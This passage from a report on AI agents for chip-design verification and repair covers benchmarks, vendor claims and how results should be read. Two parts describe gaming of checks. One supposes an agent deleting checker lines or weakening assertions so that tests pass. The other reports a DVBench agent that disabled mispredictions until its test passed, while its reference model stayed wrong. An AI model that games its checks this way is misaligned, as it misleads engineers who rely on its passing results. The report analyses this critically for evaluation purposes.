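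Du, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Repository-Level RTL Repair*, addressed this in October. Their system makes the agent write its own failing test from the bug report and check in the waveform that the reported situation really occurs. The agent then traces the fault with ready-made waveform tools. After the first edit, a program lists connected parts of the project that may need the same change, and the agent reruns the failing scenario. Du and colleagues could run 388 of the tasks:

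| Model | Usual agent program | With the added tools |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 273 (70.4%) | 312 (80.4%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 243 (62.6%) | 297 (76.5%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 258 (66.5%) | 303 (78.1%) |

The step that finds connected changes contributed more than the waveform tools. Some of the remaining tasks may be nearly impossible. On one Ibex task, the hidden test uses three ports that do not exist in the faulty version, so an agent would have to guess their names, and a good repair could fail if it used different ones. Hidden tests can also accept bad repairs.

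Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?*, found much lower scores on Phoenix-bench, a set of 511 issues from 114 projects. A patch has to pass a test that failed before, without breaking any that passed. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 solved 38.6% and Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 38.0%, although both models are newer than those tested on HWE-Bench. The tasks are more varied, and the median fix by the original developers touches three files. Agents also get the original issue text instead of a rewritten report, which may account for part of the gap.

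Telling Claude Code which files the developers had changed raised its score by only 1.4 percentage points. With this hint, it solved 120 tasks it had previously failed, but failed 113 it had previously solved. Zou and colleagues blame the new failures on unnecessary edits prompted by the hint. Some results could also have changed through ordinary variation between runs, which a second run without the hint would have revealed.

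### Patches that pass and are still wrong

Suppose an agent repairs the queue by changing a different line:

```systemverilog
assign wr_ready = !full;
```

The queue now refuses word 17 when it is full. The checker's reference model adds only words that the design accepts, so it no longer expects word 17, and the failing test passes. But the specification requires a full queue to accept a word during a read, so the patch has replaced one bug with another. The assertion that `count` stays the same when the queue accepts one word and releases another would also pass, because its left side includes `wr_ready`. Only the narrower assertion, which requires a full queue to stay full after simultaneous requests, would catch the new bug.

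This is overfitting, where a patch satisfies the tests that guided it but not the specification. Hu and colleagues measured how often it happens by having experts review patches that had passed. For functional errors, UVLLM, which used a more thorough UVM testbench, had a gap of 1.4 percentage points between the share of designs that passed and the share that the experts judged repaired. The gap was more than 30 points for each of the other methods they tested. They also found that about 10% of the faulty designs in an earlier evaluation passed its testbench without any repair.

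More checks help, but revising a patch to pass one check can make it fail another. In *Stitch*, Zonta-Roudes, Hinderling and Shinde (2026) collected 100 assertion violations in 11 implementations of on-chip bus protocols. They accepted a patch only if it made the violated assertion provable, preserved the behaviour covered by the test suite and kept every previously proved assertion true. Given only the code and the assertion, none of the models produced an acceptable patch. Counterexamples raised the total to 19, and help with locating the fault and up to five rounds of feedback raised it to 61. Some patches satisfied the assertion but failed the test suite. When shown the failing tests, the models fixed those specific failures but broke other behaviour, and none of the failed patches became acceptable.

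It therefore matters whether the final test is separate from the one that guided the repair. On Phoenix-bench, Claude Code's score rose from 38.6% to 84.0% and Codex's from 38.0% to 82.0% after each saw the log from the benchmark's own test once. This shows how valuable a precise failure report is, but the same test then judged the new patches. VeriTrace's perfect score has the same limitation, since its loop runs until the benchmark's testbench passes. Zheng and colleagues warn that repairs can pass the available checks without capturing the design's intent.

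An agent that can edit the check could make a failure disappear even more easily by deleting the checker's `$error` line, weakening the assertion, or adding an assumption that the producer never writes to a full queue. It might do so deliberately or because it has misjudged where the fault lies, but the queue would still lose word 17. The checks in *SparseCraft* treat any edit outside a permitted set of files as a fault. *GRODE-RTL* (2026) describes a setup in which the agent can make only small edits and never sees the correct design. A separate tool then uses equivalence checking to compare the patched design with the correct one. That comparison would reject the `wr_ready` patch, but a team repairing new logic has no correct version to compare against.

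Banning all changes to checks would also block some correct repairs, because the fault is sometimes in the testbench. Bai and colleagues tried FVDebug on two failures from NVIDIA designs of more than half a million lines each, and neither required a change to the RTL. In one, a counter in the formal testbench did not account for a path by which data entered. In the other, the testbench lacked a constraint on legal inputs, and an expert agreed that adding one was the right fix. On the faulty queue, a similar constraint would hide the bug. An agent can propose such a change, but someone else should compare it with the specification and rerun the mutants to check whether the new testbench still catches them.

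### How much time does it save?

None of these studies reports a controlled comparison of engineers' time with and without the tool. Hu and colleagues state that UVLLM was up to 48 times faster than experienced engineers, but they describe no trial in which both debugged the same designs under the same conditions. FVDebug took four and six minutes on the two industrial failures, but Bai and colleagues do not report how long the engineers took to diagnose them, and two cases would be too few to estimate an average saving.

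The time an agent takes to produce a patch is also only part of the time needed to fix a bug. An engineer has to review the patch, and a convincing explanation of the wrong cause can delay the search for the right one. A fair trial would randomly assign comparable bugs to engineers with and without the agent. It would measure the time until a correct patch passed independent review, including the hours people spent on patches they later rejected.

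## How well do current models score on verification benchmarks, and what do the scores mean?

The researchers in the previous sections mostly chose their own designs, tools and scoring rules, which makes their results hard to compare. A benchmark fixes the tasks and scoring in advance. On a benchmark NVIDIA published in 2025, the best agent now averages 97% across categories that include stimulus, checkers, assertions and debugging. On another benchmark, from November 2026, agents must build a complete testbench from a specification, and the best one succeeds on 21% of the designs. The benchmarks differ in how much of the work people have done for the agent beforehand, how many attempts it gets, and what counts as success.

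### Small coding exercises

*VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023), the best-known hardware benchmark, contains 156 exercises from HDLBits. A model reads the description of a small circuit and writes the RTL, and a simulator compares its outputs with those of a correct solution. On the second version, GPT-4o solved 63% in one attempt. By January 2025, ChipAgents (2025), a startup that sells AI agents for chip design, reported solving 152 of the 156 (97.4%) and listed two rival agents at 95.7% and 94.2%.

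Only five exercises separate the first of these agents from the third. Luck could explain a difference that small, and so could errors in the benchmark, since some of VerilogEval's own testbenches rejected correct designs. The exercises are still useful for identifying weak models, but no longer for ranking strong ones.

Scores for writing designs are also weak evidence of verification ability. A model that correctly implements the 16-entry queue, including the rule about simultaneous requests, might still not test a full queue with a write and a read together, or might write a checker that misses the lost word.

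### Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems

NVIDIA's researchers built a broader benchmark, which Pinckney, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (CVDP). About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems from scratch, and 783 survived the quality checks:

| Group | Categories, with number of problems | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Writing RTL | from a specification (115), completing partial code (94), modifying code (82), improving code (41), combining existing modules (26) | 358 |
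| Verification | assertions (98), stimulus (86), checkers (71), debugging (47) | 302 |
| Comprehension | matching RTL to specifications (34), questions about RTL (34), matching testbenches to test plans (29), questions about testbenches (26) | 123 |

In the 617 non-agentic problems, the model receives everything in one prompt and answers once. In the other 166, an agent works in a small project folder and can run tools such as a simulator. Both types supply only the relevant files, so the model never has to search a large project for them.

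A hidden test program scores the code. For the matching tasks, a formula called BLEU measures how much the answer's wording overlaps with a reference. A language model grades the answers to questions. The testbench and assertion categories need a commercial simulator, so researchers without a licence often leave them out.

The original results show how far verification lagged behind writing RTL in 2025. These are average scores for one attempt at the non-agentic problems:

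| Category | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 53% | 45% | 32% |
| RTL from a specification | 48% | 44% | 31% |
| Stimulus | 25% | 16% | 21% |
| Assertions | 19% | 12% | 13% |
| Checkers | 6% | 10% | 5% |

Models often failed to write valid testbench code. No general hardware agent existed, so the team had to run the agentic problems as single prompts. Claude passed none of the checker tasks among them.

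These scores are now out of date. In 2026, NVIDIA reported results for ACE-RTL, an agent in which one component writes code, another analyses the simulator's feedback, and a third selects what to carry into the next attempt. With NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model, it averaged 97.1% over the five RTL-writing categories and the four verification categories. It averaged 95.2% with Kimi K2.6 and 92.1% with GLM 5.2. If all nine categories count equally, the weakest must score at least about 74% with Nemotron, because a lower score would pull the average below 97.1% even if the other eight were perfect. That is a very large improvement on the original 2025 results for the 783 published problems, in which no model exceeded 13% on checkers.

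*ChipArc* (Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original ACE-RTL evaluation counted a task as solved if any of five trials solved it, and that each trial ran five parallel processes for up to 30 rounds. If NVIDIA kept that rule, the new scores show the share of tasks the agent solved at least once in five trials, which can be much higher than its success rate in a single trial. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task in any one trial would score about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵).

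ChipArc, an agent from the Belgian research institute imec, used Kimi K3 to solve 89 of 92 CVDP tasks with a single trial each. The result supports the high scores for writing and repairing RTL, but it does not confirm those for stimulus, checkers and assertions, because none of the 92 tasks covers these.

CVDP's testbench and assertion tasks also start from a human-written test plan. For the queue, the plan might include "write and read together when full", so the model only has to turn that line into code. Deciding to include the line is arguably harder. According to the industry consortium Si2, a new version of the benchmark, released in June 2026, adds 100 larger problems with planted bugs from more than 40 open-source projects.

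### Five verification skills, one at a time

Wan, Wong and colleagues, in *FIXME*, published in March 2026, cover only verification. They drew 747 tasks from public hardware projects and tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, with five attempts per task:

| Area | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding specifications | 149 | the only area in which any model passed more than half |
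| Reference models | 111 | no model above 50% |
| Testbenches | 158 | no model above 50%; line and toggle coverage also below 50% |
| Assertions | 61 | no model above 50% |
| Debugging | 268 | no model above 50% |

The specification tasks are multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so a model can earn some points by guessing. Averaged over all models and areas, 66% of the answers had valid syntax and 38% worked. These models are at least a generation behind the best models of late 2026 and were tested without an agent's tools, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well current systems perform.

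A separate experiment in FIXME is less dated. The team graded the same AI-written reference models twice, first with the testbenches that came with the public designs and then with versions that human experts had improved. The original, low-coverage testbenches had missed about 30% of the errors, and GPT-4.1's pass rate fell by roughly 27% with the improved ones. Scores on any benchmark that takes its tests from public projects may be inflated for the same reason.

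FIXME's tasks are also independent, so a model that misreads a specification in one task starts the next with a fresh description. In a real project, the misreading would carry over into the test plan, the reference model and the checkers.

### A complete testbench

Qian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DVBench*, preserve that dependence. An agent receives a specification and the ports of a design, and has to write a list of features, a test plan, a reference model and a full UVM testbench. The 95 designs range from 142 to 22,722 lines. The agent cannot see the RTL, but it can run its testbench on the correct design and read the results. A submission succeeds only if it meets all five conditions in this table:

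| Condition | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testbench compiles | 100% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Accepts the correct design | 94.7% | 93.7% | 96.8% |
| Reference model is exactly right | 70.5% | 71.6% | 58.9% |
| Detects all ten mutants | 55.8% | 43.2% | 46.3% |
| At least 90% on four kinds of code coverage | 36.8% | 35.8% | 29.5% |
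| **All five** | **21.1%** | **16.8%** | **14.7%** |

The bottom row understates the agents' ability. GPT-6 Astra's testbenches detected 86% of the mutants on average, and a testbench that catches nine out of ten is useful even though it counts as a failure here. The agents also worked without coverage reports, which verification engineers and the coverage loops described earlier rely on. With them, more submissions would probably meet the coverage condition, which was the hardest one. Qian and colleagues do not compare the agents with engineers working under the same restrictions, so it is unclear how far 21% is from good human work.

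High coverage did not guarantee that a testbench caught faults. GPT-6 Astra met the coverage condition on 35 designs but missed at least one mutant on ten of them. One of its testbenches, for a queue like the one in this report's running example, accepted the correct design, met every coverage target and had an exact reference model, yet detected only four of the ten mutants. One undetected mutant let new data through during the high half of the clock cycle. The testbench changed the data only during the low half, so the fault never had an effect.

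A testbench can also accept a correct design even though its reference model is wrong. GPT-6 Astra's testbenches accepted 90 correct designs, but for 26 of them the reference model made mistakes on inputs that someone else had chosen. The agent writes both the stimulus and the reference model, so its tests can miss the situations it has misunderstood.

DeepSeek's work on a processor's instruction-fetch queue shows how this can happen. The reference model's output kept differing from the correct design's when the processor had to recover from a wrongly predicted branch. The agent first got a clean run after removing such mispredictions from part of the test. Later changes brought the errors back, so it restored an earlier version and switched off mispredictions after a reset. The final testbench passed on the correct design, but its reference model was wrong at 1,888 of 24,561 comparison points.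 The agent used almost 99 million tokens.

Qian and colleagues examined 50 failed attempts by GPT-6 Astra from an earlier version of the evaluation. The main cause was inadequate tests in 35 of them and errors in the reference model in 13. In the other two, the simulations were too long.

### From specification to finished design

In October 2026, NVIDIA and ChipAgents released a benchmark for autonomous chip design, called Build-a-Chip-Bench according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (Eastmoney, 2026). ChipAgents told The Information that the best agent, which used Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16.6% (*Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*). William Wang, the chief executive of ChipAgents, said the benchmark is harder than existing ones because it covers the full design flow, according to a summary by 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn).

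An agent could verify its logic perfectly and still fail at timing or layout, so the 16.6% is not a verification score. Neither a breakdown by task nor the scoring rules appear to be public, so the figure could mean that the agent finished one project in six or that it earned partial credit on all of them.

ChipAgents also has a commercial interest in the result, since a low score for general-purpose models makes specialised products look more necessary. Quartz (2026) reported that the company is developing a chip-design model with NVIDIA and that Wang declined to say whether NVIDIA is an investor. This commercial interest is a reason to publish the tasks, though it isn't evidence that the score is wrong.

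*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents on 24 digital and 9 analogue tasks that run from a specification to a physical layout. Only 25% of the digital submissions met all the functional and physical requirements. A low score is at least plausible for work this broad. Agents had trouble keeping a design valid while they improved it.

### Why scores are hard to compare

A model may have seen a benchmark's answers in its training data, a problem called contamination. Most benchmark designs come from public code, and a popular benchmark becomes public text itself. The FIXME team rewrote its specifications to make memorised answers less useful, and NVIDIA filters benchmark problems out of Nemotron's training data. Qian and colleagues hid parts of DVBench's specifications and had four models guess the missing words. The models recovered at most 5% of the passages exactly. This shows that they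 had not memorised the specifications, which experts wrote for the benchmark, but they could still have seen the RTL designs, which came from GitHub.

FIXME's largest class of designs starts at 200 lines, and many CVDP problems fit into a few thousand tokens. Results on these small designs may not carry over to a block like the 155,000-line page-table walker, where UCAgent needed an engineer's help.

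Scores based on few tasks and few runs are imprecise. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 20 of 95 designs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 30% for its success rate. Its lead of four designs over Claude Opus 5.5 could easily be due to chance. The choice of tasks can matter even more. In CVDP's error analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 23% of about 100 checker problems in one run, but averaged 6% over five runs on the 53 problems that remained after quality filtering.

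Benchmark scores depend partly on the program around the model, the test feedback it receives and its budget. In *Trace2Skill* (2026), Claude Code and Codex each solved 12 of 24 CVDP tasks. ChipArc solved 89 of 92 tasks from the same four categories, but with a newer model and a different procedure. It runs each candidate through the benchmark's own tests, shows the model part of the output, and continues until a candidate passes or the budget runs out. The budget allows 18 rounds of repair, a fresh start and $11 per task. On Phoenix-bench, repair agents more than doubled their scores after seeing the final test's log once. On DVBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 14 designs in Claude Code and 10 in Codex.

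Some benchmark tests accept wrong designs. Wang and colleagues re-examined 448 designs from ChipArc that had passed CVDP's official tests and found that 31 of them (7%) were wrong. The true share may be higher, because they had correct designs to compare against for only 216. New tests based on the errors they found rejected 22 of the 31. The faulty tests inflated the scores but did not change the ranking of the systems. *ChipBench* has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Wang and colleagues could use only 43 of its 44 design-writing tasks because the official checking files for the other were invalid.

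The faulty queue could also pass such a test if the benchmark's random inputs almost never filled it, as with the fast consumer in the first section. The model that wrote the faulty line would then get full marks.

### From single tasks to a whole project

Even an accurate score for single tasks can give a misleading picture of a project. Suppose that verifying a block takes 20 tasks, each of which depends on the ones before it, and that an agent gets each task right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is

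0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. Real errors are not fully independent. The five success rates for GPT-6 Astra on DVBench multiply to 14%, but it met all five conditions on 21% of the designs, because a design that is easy in one respect tends to be easy in others.

Retries change the result dramatically if a checker reliably detects wrong work. With two attempts per task, the agent fails only if both are wrong, which happens 1% of the time, and the chance of finishing all 20 tasks rises to 82%. The table adds two less favourable cases, in which the agent retries until the checker accepts its work:

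| Procedure | All 20 tasks right |
|---|---|
| One attempt per task | 12% |
| Up to two attempts, perfect checker | 82% |
| Up to three attempts, perfect checker | 98% |
| Unlimited attempts, perfect checker, but each task has a 5% chance of being beyond the agent | 36% |
| Unlimited attempts, but the checker misses 30% of wrong results | 52% |

In the fourth case, the average first-attempt success rate can still be 90%, but retries cannot help with a task that the agent always gets wrong. The checker rejects every attempt at that task, so an engineer at least knows which task needs their help.

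The last case uses the share of errors that the weak testbenches missed in FIXME. Out of every 100 attempts, 90 are right, 7 are wrong and rejected, and 3 are wrong but accepted. Of the 93 accepted results, 90 are right, or 96.8%, so the chance that all 20 results in a project are right is 0.968²⁰, or about 52%. The agent completes all 20 tasks in every project and every accepted result has passed its check, but in almost half of the projects at least one of those results is wrong. The record of passed checks looks the same in these projects as in the others.

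## What happens when companies use AI on real chips?

Most chip-verification teams now use AI, but few use it throughout their work. In 2026 the three main suppliers of chip-design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, all introduced agents that run verification tools and act on the results. Cadence claims a 40-fold speedup and Synopsys up to 50-fold, but neither has named the design it measured or described the comparison well enough for anyone to repeat it. No one has published evidence on whether these agents change the number of bugs that reach silicon.

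### How widely teams use AI

The industry survey described in the first section reported on AI for the first time in its 2026 edition. Siemens found that 82.8% of the 604 participants used AI beyond evaluation or pilot projects, but only 9.0% of all participants described it as broadly integrated across the verification flow. The leading uses were debugging, generating testbenches and tests, and analysing coverage. Participants most often reported better productivity and faster debugging as benefits, but these were their own judgements, not measurements.

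The 82.8% covers more than language models, because the survey's definition of AI also includes conventional machine learning and optimisation. A team whose simulator learns which random tests to favour counts the same as a team whose agent writes testbenches. Siemens does distinguish modes of use, such as an assistant that writes a script, a regression system that adjusts itself using coverage, and a workflow that plans and carries out several tasks. The regression system needs no language model, while the other two usually do.

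Even debugging, one of the leading uses, may not involve a language model. In a presentation of its own verification products, Siemens (2025) assigned generative AI to creating code and tests, "predictive AI" to regressions and debugging, and "analytical AI" to analysis.

The main barriers survey participants named were integration with existing tools, the availability and quality of data, and trust or explainability. Cost was not among them. *When AI No Longer Just Assists but Controls EDA Workflows*, an All About Industries interview with Siemens, suggests why integration is hard. Chip-design jobs often run on secure local clusters with old scheduling software and very large datasets. Much of the knowledge needed to configure the tools is also missing from public training data, so a general-purpose agent may set up a run incorrectly. Siemens has a commercial interest in describing these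 problems because it sells an agent designed to solve them, but the survey participants named similar problems.

### What the agents decide

Suppose an engineer asks a commercial agent to verify the 16-entry queue. The agent's language model reads the specification, lists the situations to test, writes the testbench and assertions, and chooses what to run. A conventional simulator or formal tool runs them and returns a pass, a failure or a proof. Depending on the result, the model then adds a test, corrects the testbench or reports a bug in the queue.

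The simulator reliably shows what the queue did in those tests. But the model chose the tests and wrote the checker, so the result is reliable only if both are sound.

Cadence's agent came from ChipStack, a startup the company bought in November 2025. Slides for Cadence by Alpert (2025) describe separate agents that analyse the specification, write the verification plan, produce the testbench and related files, generate RTL, run the tools, and debug the results. The agents get their evidence from Cadence's established simulator, Xcelium, and its formal tool, Jasper. In June, Cadence (2026) announced a version that runs the whole loop on its own while engineers "inspect, guide and collaborate as needed". It runs inside OpenShell, NVIDIA software that restricts which tools and data an agent can reach.

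In Synopsys' AgentEngineer, one agent directs the others. Synopsys (2026) said in July that this agent breaks a verification goal into tasks using the specification, the design, existing tests and the engineer's instructions. Specialised agents then write the test plan, work to increase coverage and trace failures. According to Semiconductor Engineering, Synopsys' debugging agents read waveforms, assertion results, logs and coverage data. Design & Reuse's *Inside Synopsys' AgentEngineer* notes that engineers can configure checkpoints in the workflow. Synopsys' *Teaching Agentic AI to Think Like an Engineer* recommends human review wherever mistakes are costly, with a record of every step the agent takes.

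The agents from both companies can also generate RTL. Synopsys' *Long-Horizon Domain-Specific Agents Across Silicon to Systems* lists RTL generation between interpreting the specification and planning the tests. One misreading of the specification could therefore affect both the RTL and the testbench. A buyer would want to know whether separate agents read the specification independently and whether an engineer reviews their interpretation before the agents write any code.

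*Siemens Reveals Agentic Questa* (Murphy, 2026) describes a toolkit that adds agents to Questa One, Siemens's verification platform. Siemens (2026) presents another product, Fuse, as a coordination layer. Fuse runs tools across the whole design process, from generating RTL to laying out circuit boards. According to Design & Reuse's *Siemens Automates Chip Design with AI Agents*, Fuse can use language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and conventional engines recheck the models' output.

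Siemens calls this rechecking "self-verifying". It works well for physical questions, because an engine can calculate how fast a logic gate switches without using the model. It is weaker for functional verification, because a simulator can show that the queue rejected word 17 but not whether the specification allowed that.

ChipAgents, the startup behind one of the VerilogEval results in the previous section, sells agents that read a specification, then write, run and revise tests without step-by-step guidance. The Next Web's *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design* puts the startup's total funding at about $134 million. ChipAgents says several chipmakers use its platform in production, but no one has independently audited that claim.

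Downing (2026) points out in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the vendors mean different things by "autonomous". Cadence labels its latest version Level 5. Synopsys (2026) demonstrated a Level 4 workflow in March and by July was calling its verification agent fully autonomous. These labels do not show how often an engineer had to step in, which would be a more useful measure.

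### What customers could use by December 2026

| Product | Status |
|---|---|
| Cadence ChipStack | first version launched in February; early access to the Level 5 version planned for the second half of 2026 |
| Synopsys AgentEngineer | customer evaluations from July; general availability planned for the end of 2026 |
| Synopsys debugging workflow on Microsoft's Discovery platform | open for evaluation since July |
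| Siemens Questa One Agentic Toolkit and Fuse | introduced in March |
| ChipAgents | in commercial use |
| GPT-Synopsys | announced on 30 September; in development |

Synopsys had more than 50 customer engagements with AgentEngineer under way by October, according to Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Expands Agentic AI Across Semiconductor Design With AgentEngineer and Autopilot*. An engagement could be anything from a short trial to use on a product. AMD is evaluating the debugging workflow but had not announced a commitment to use it when Synopsys (2026) introduced it.

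The clearest example of adoption by a named company is Rambus, a chip company that agreed in October to deploy ChipAgents' platform companywide for both design and verification (Evertiq, *Rambus, ChipAgents to accelerate chip design with agentic AI*, 2026). The agreement shows that Rambus considers the agents worth using, but it is too early for results from finished chips.

Synopsys and OpenAI will develop a specialised model called GPT-Synopsys. According to *OpenAI 同新思达成合作，共同开发 GPT-Synopsys 芯片设计模型* (杨, 2026), engineers will give a goal to agents that run Synopsys' tools, interpret the results, change the design and repeat. The engineers will then review the verified results. By then, a wrong decision made early on may be hard to spot.

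### The headline claims

To interpret a speedup, the reader needs to know which design the team used, what it compared the agent with, which step it timed and who took the measurements. The table checks the main claims for these details. The last row, the Infineon experiment from the section on machine learning, is an example of more complete reporting.

| Claim | Design | Baseline | What was measured | Source of the figure |
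|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence: RTL validation over 40 times faster | not named | a "typical" five-week loop | one verification loop | Cadence |
| Synopsys: up to 50 times faster, with 20% more coverage | not named | "traditional" workflows without AgentEngineer | time to validated RTL | Synopsys; later credited to unnamed "market leaders" |
| Synopsys: 25–40% shorter debugging | not named | not described | debug cycle time | early evaluations reported by Synopsys |
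| ChipAgents: 80% less time | OpenTitan | not described | not described | ChipAgents |
| Infineon: 60% fewer tests | radar signal processor | random selection from the same pool | tests needed to close or nearly close coverage | the researchers |

Cadence's figure of a 40-fold speedup, from five weeks to less than a day, counts the nights and weekends when engineers aren't working. Five weeks contain 840 hours, and a fortieth of that is 21 hours. But an engineer who works 40 hours a week puts in only 200 hours over five weeks, and by that measure an agent that needs 21 hours is less than 10 times faster. The shorter wait is still valuable, but it is not a 40-fold saving in labour.

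The figure may also be partly a forecast, because Cadence's announcement gives it in a sentence about how NVIDIA's engineers "will use" the agents. Elsewhere Cadence refers to existing "leading-edge deployments" but doesn't name any of the designs.

The meaning of Synopsys' figure depends on what counts as validated. An agent could reach a clean run sooner than an engineer because it wrote better tests or because its checker missed more faults. On DVBench, the benchmark of complete testbenches from the previous section, many testbenches that accepted the correct design missed planted faults.

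The additional coverage does not settle this, because coverage does not measure the checker. It is also unclear what kind of coverage improved, or whether the 20% gain is relative or in percentage points. Starting from 80%, the first would give 96% and the second 100%.

By September, Synopsys was listing a much smaller number beside the 50-fold speedup. In Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*, the demonstrated results also include a 30% increase in productivity. Both can be true if the agent speeds up only part of the work. If a share *f* of a team's time becomes 50 times faster and the rest stays the same, the overall speedup is

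1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/50)

A 50-fold speedup on about 24% of the work would produce a 30% overall gain. If all verification became 50 times faster, a project that spends 49% of its time on verification would take about half as long. The 50-fold and 30% figures may come from different customers or tasks, so this calculation is only a guide to how they could fit together.

Other overall productivity figures are also far below 50-fold. Synopsys reports increases of up to twofold among early customers of its multi-agent workflow, and up to fivefold in some cases. The Component Club's *Synopsys Expands AI Capabilities For Chip Design Workflows* (2025) mentions an AI infrastructure company that validated ten design components in ten days and reported a 35% gain. These figures also lack a published baseline, but they are closer to what a manager could use to plan a project.

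Faster computers can also make it harder to measure an AI agent's effect. NVIDIA reports that its Vera processor runs Synopsys' simulator and Cadence's formal tool 1.5 times as fast as AMD-based systems do (Burt, 2026, *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents*). A team that adopted an agent and new processors at the same time would have to separate their effects.

Siemens' best-known figure, a more than tenfold speedup, is for library characterisation, which calculates the delay and power of the standard logic gates used to build chips. This is a separate task from functional verification.

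In *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*, an analyst's review of the three companies' announcements, Burke (2026) asks whether Synopsys will release its agent with "named customers and audited baselines". He is still fairly enthusiastic, and he sees the interest from NVIDIA and AMD as a sign of real demand because both urgently need to design chips faster. But NVIDIA also supplies the models and software that these agents run on, so its endorsement is not independent.

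### Debugging in production

Claims about debugging are the easiest to believe, because an engineer can check each explanation against the waveform. *Towards a Fully AI-Native EDA Stack*, a talk at the 2026 Design Automation Conference, described agents that work on real failures in both single blocks and full chips. They produced a root cause and a suggested fix in under 15 minutes, and their first attempt succeeded 70% of the time. The abstract does not give the number of failures or compare the agents with engineers.

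The time saved depends heavily on how long an engineer takes to check the agent's answer. Suppose a failure takes two hours to diagnose by hand, and checking the agent's explanation takes half an hour. In the 30% of cases where the agent is wrong, the engineer spends that half hour and then the full two hours. The average is

0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.1 hours

which saves 45%. If checking takes an hour, the average rises to 1.6 hours and the saving falls to 20%. Synopsys' reported reduction of 25 to 40% lies within this range, so it is plausible for an agent of similar accuracy. If debugging takes nearly half of verification engineers' time, as estimated earlier, a reduction of that size would free about 12 to 20% of their time. The calculation assumes that the engineer always recognises a wrong explanation.

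The speakers argued that infrastructure, integration and trust now limit these systems more than the models' capabilities do, and the survey participants named similar barriers. This may well be right for debugging, but the models' capabilities still seem to also limit building a complete testbench. The best agent on DVBench succeeded on only 21% of the designs, even though the researchers had already set up the tools.

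### The NVIDIA and Cadence case study

The most detailed public account of a commercial agent on industrial designs is a talk by Adhikary and Ashton, of Cadence and NVIDIA, at the computer-architecture conference ISCA in 2026. They put OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, in charge of ChipStack. Engineers gave it only high-level goals in ordinary language. The system then followed these steps:

1. It built a description of how the design works, which Cadence calls a mental model.
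2. It planned the verification and wrote SystemVerilog testbenches and formal properties.
3. It ran the testbenches in Xcelium and the properties in Jasper.
4. It sorted the failures and decided what to do next.
5. It saved the files from every stage so that engineers could audit them.

The two test designs were CPIPE, a block with complicated communication protocols, and a smaller bridge that connects a simple bus, called APB, to control signals. Adhikary and Ashton scored the work on seven measures like those a team would use at sign-off, which is a much better test than counting lines of generated code.

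The saved files also let engineers catch mistakes early. An engineer could read the mental model of the queue, notice that it omits the rule about simultaneous requests, and add the rule before the agent writes a reference model that also lacks it.

However, Adhikary and Ashton describe their evidence on productivity as "directional", meaning that it suggests an improvement without establishing its size. The abstract gives no figures for time saved, bugs found or false passes. Two blocks are also too few to estimate a success rate, since an agent that works on half of all blocks would succeed on both a quarter of the time. The study shows that a general coding agent can operate commercial simulation and formal tools through a full verification loop, but it does not provide the missing baseline for Cadence's 40-fold claim.

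### Why nobody knows whether fewer bugs escape

Companies keep their RTL, bug records and specifications confidential, so outsiders cannot rerun a vendor's test or count the bugs the agent missed. The vendor also chooses which results to publish. If 50 customers try an agent and one reports an exceptional speedup, the vendor can advertise "up to" that speedup without publishing the other 49 results.

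Even a customer with full access to its own records would still lack a control for comparison, because companies seldom build the same chip twice, once with an agent and once without. If a team introduces an agent on its next chip and finds fewer bugs in the laboratory, the agent may have helped, or the new chip may have reused more proven blocks. Teams may also try agents first on blocks with good specifications, which are easier to verify by any method.

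The survey cannot settle the question either. First-silicon success fell to 5% while most participants were using AI, but teams with the hardest chips may also be the most eager to adopt it. Comparing users with non-users would not help much, because only about 16 of the 320 participants who worked on chips with fixed logic reported first-silicon success. If 17% of them were non-users, as in the whole sample, and AI made no difference, the expected number of successes among non-users would be less than three. One or two more or fewer successes in that group would change the comparison completely.

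A study designed to test whether agents improve first-silicon success would need about 430 projects with agents and 430 without. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. The study would also take time, because many of the first projects to use these agents have yet to produce silicon. Most of the agents became available in 2026, and a chip can take years to reach the market.

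AI has already contributed to at least one manufactured chip. OpenAI reported in November that its models had optimised circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models. This is evidence of progress in design, but it provides little evidence about verification agents, because engineers can compare an optimised circuit with the working original, while an agent verifying a new block has no such reference.

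A company could get an answer sooner by counting bugs instead of respins. It could pair blocks of similar size and difficulty, randomly assign one of each pair to a team with an agent, and give both teams the same deadline. Engineers who did not know which blocks had gone to the team with the agent would record every bug that later surfaced in full-chip simulation or the laboratory. Each chip contains many blocks, so a few projects might show a large difference. The company could publish the bug counts and the engineers' hours without revealing any RTL.

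## Why is verification such a demanding test of AI reliability?

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, had a fault in its division circuit that produced a wrong answer for about one in nine billion random pairs of numbers. The chip gave no warning of these errors. Intel could not repair chips it had already sold, and replacing the faulty ones eventually cost the company $475 million. Rare, silent faults like this are hard for both engineers and AI systems to find. AI adds another difficulty, because the same model may write both a design and its checker and make the same mistake in both.

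### The Pentium division bug

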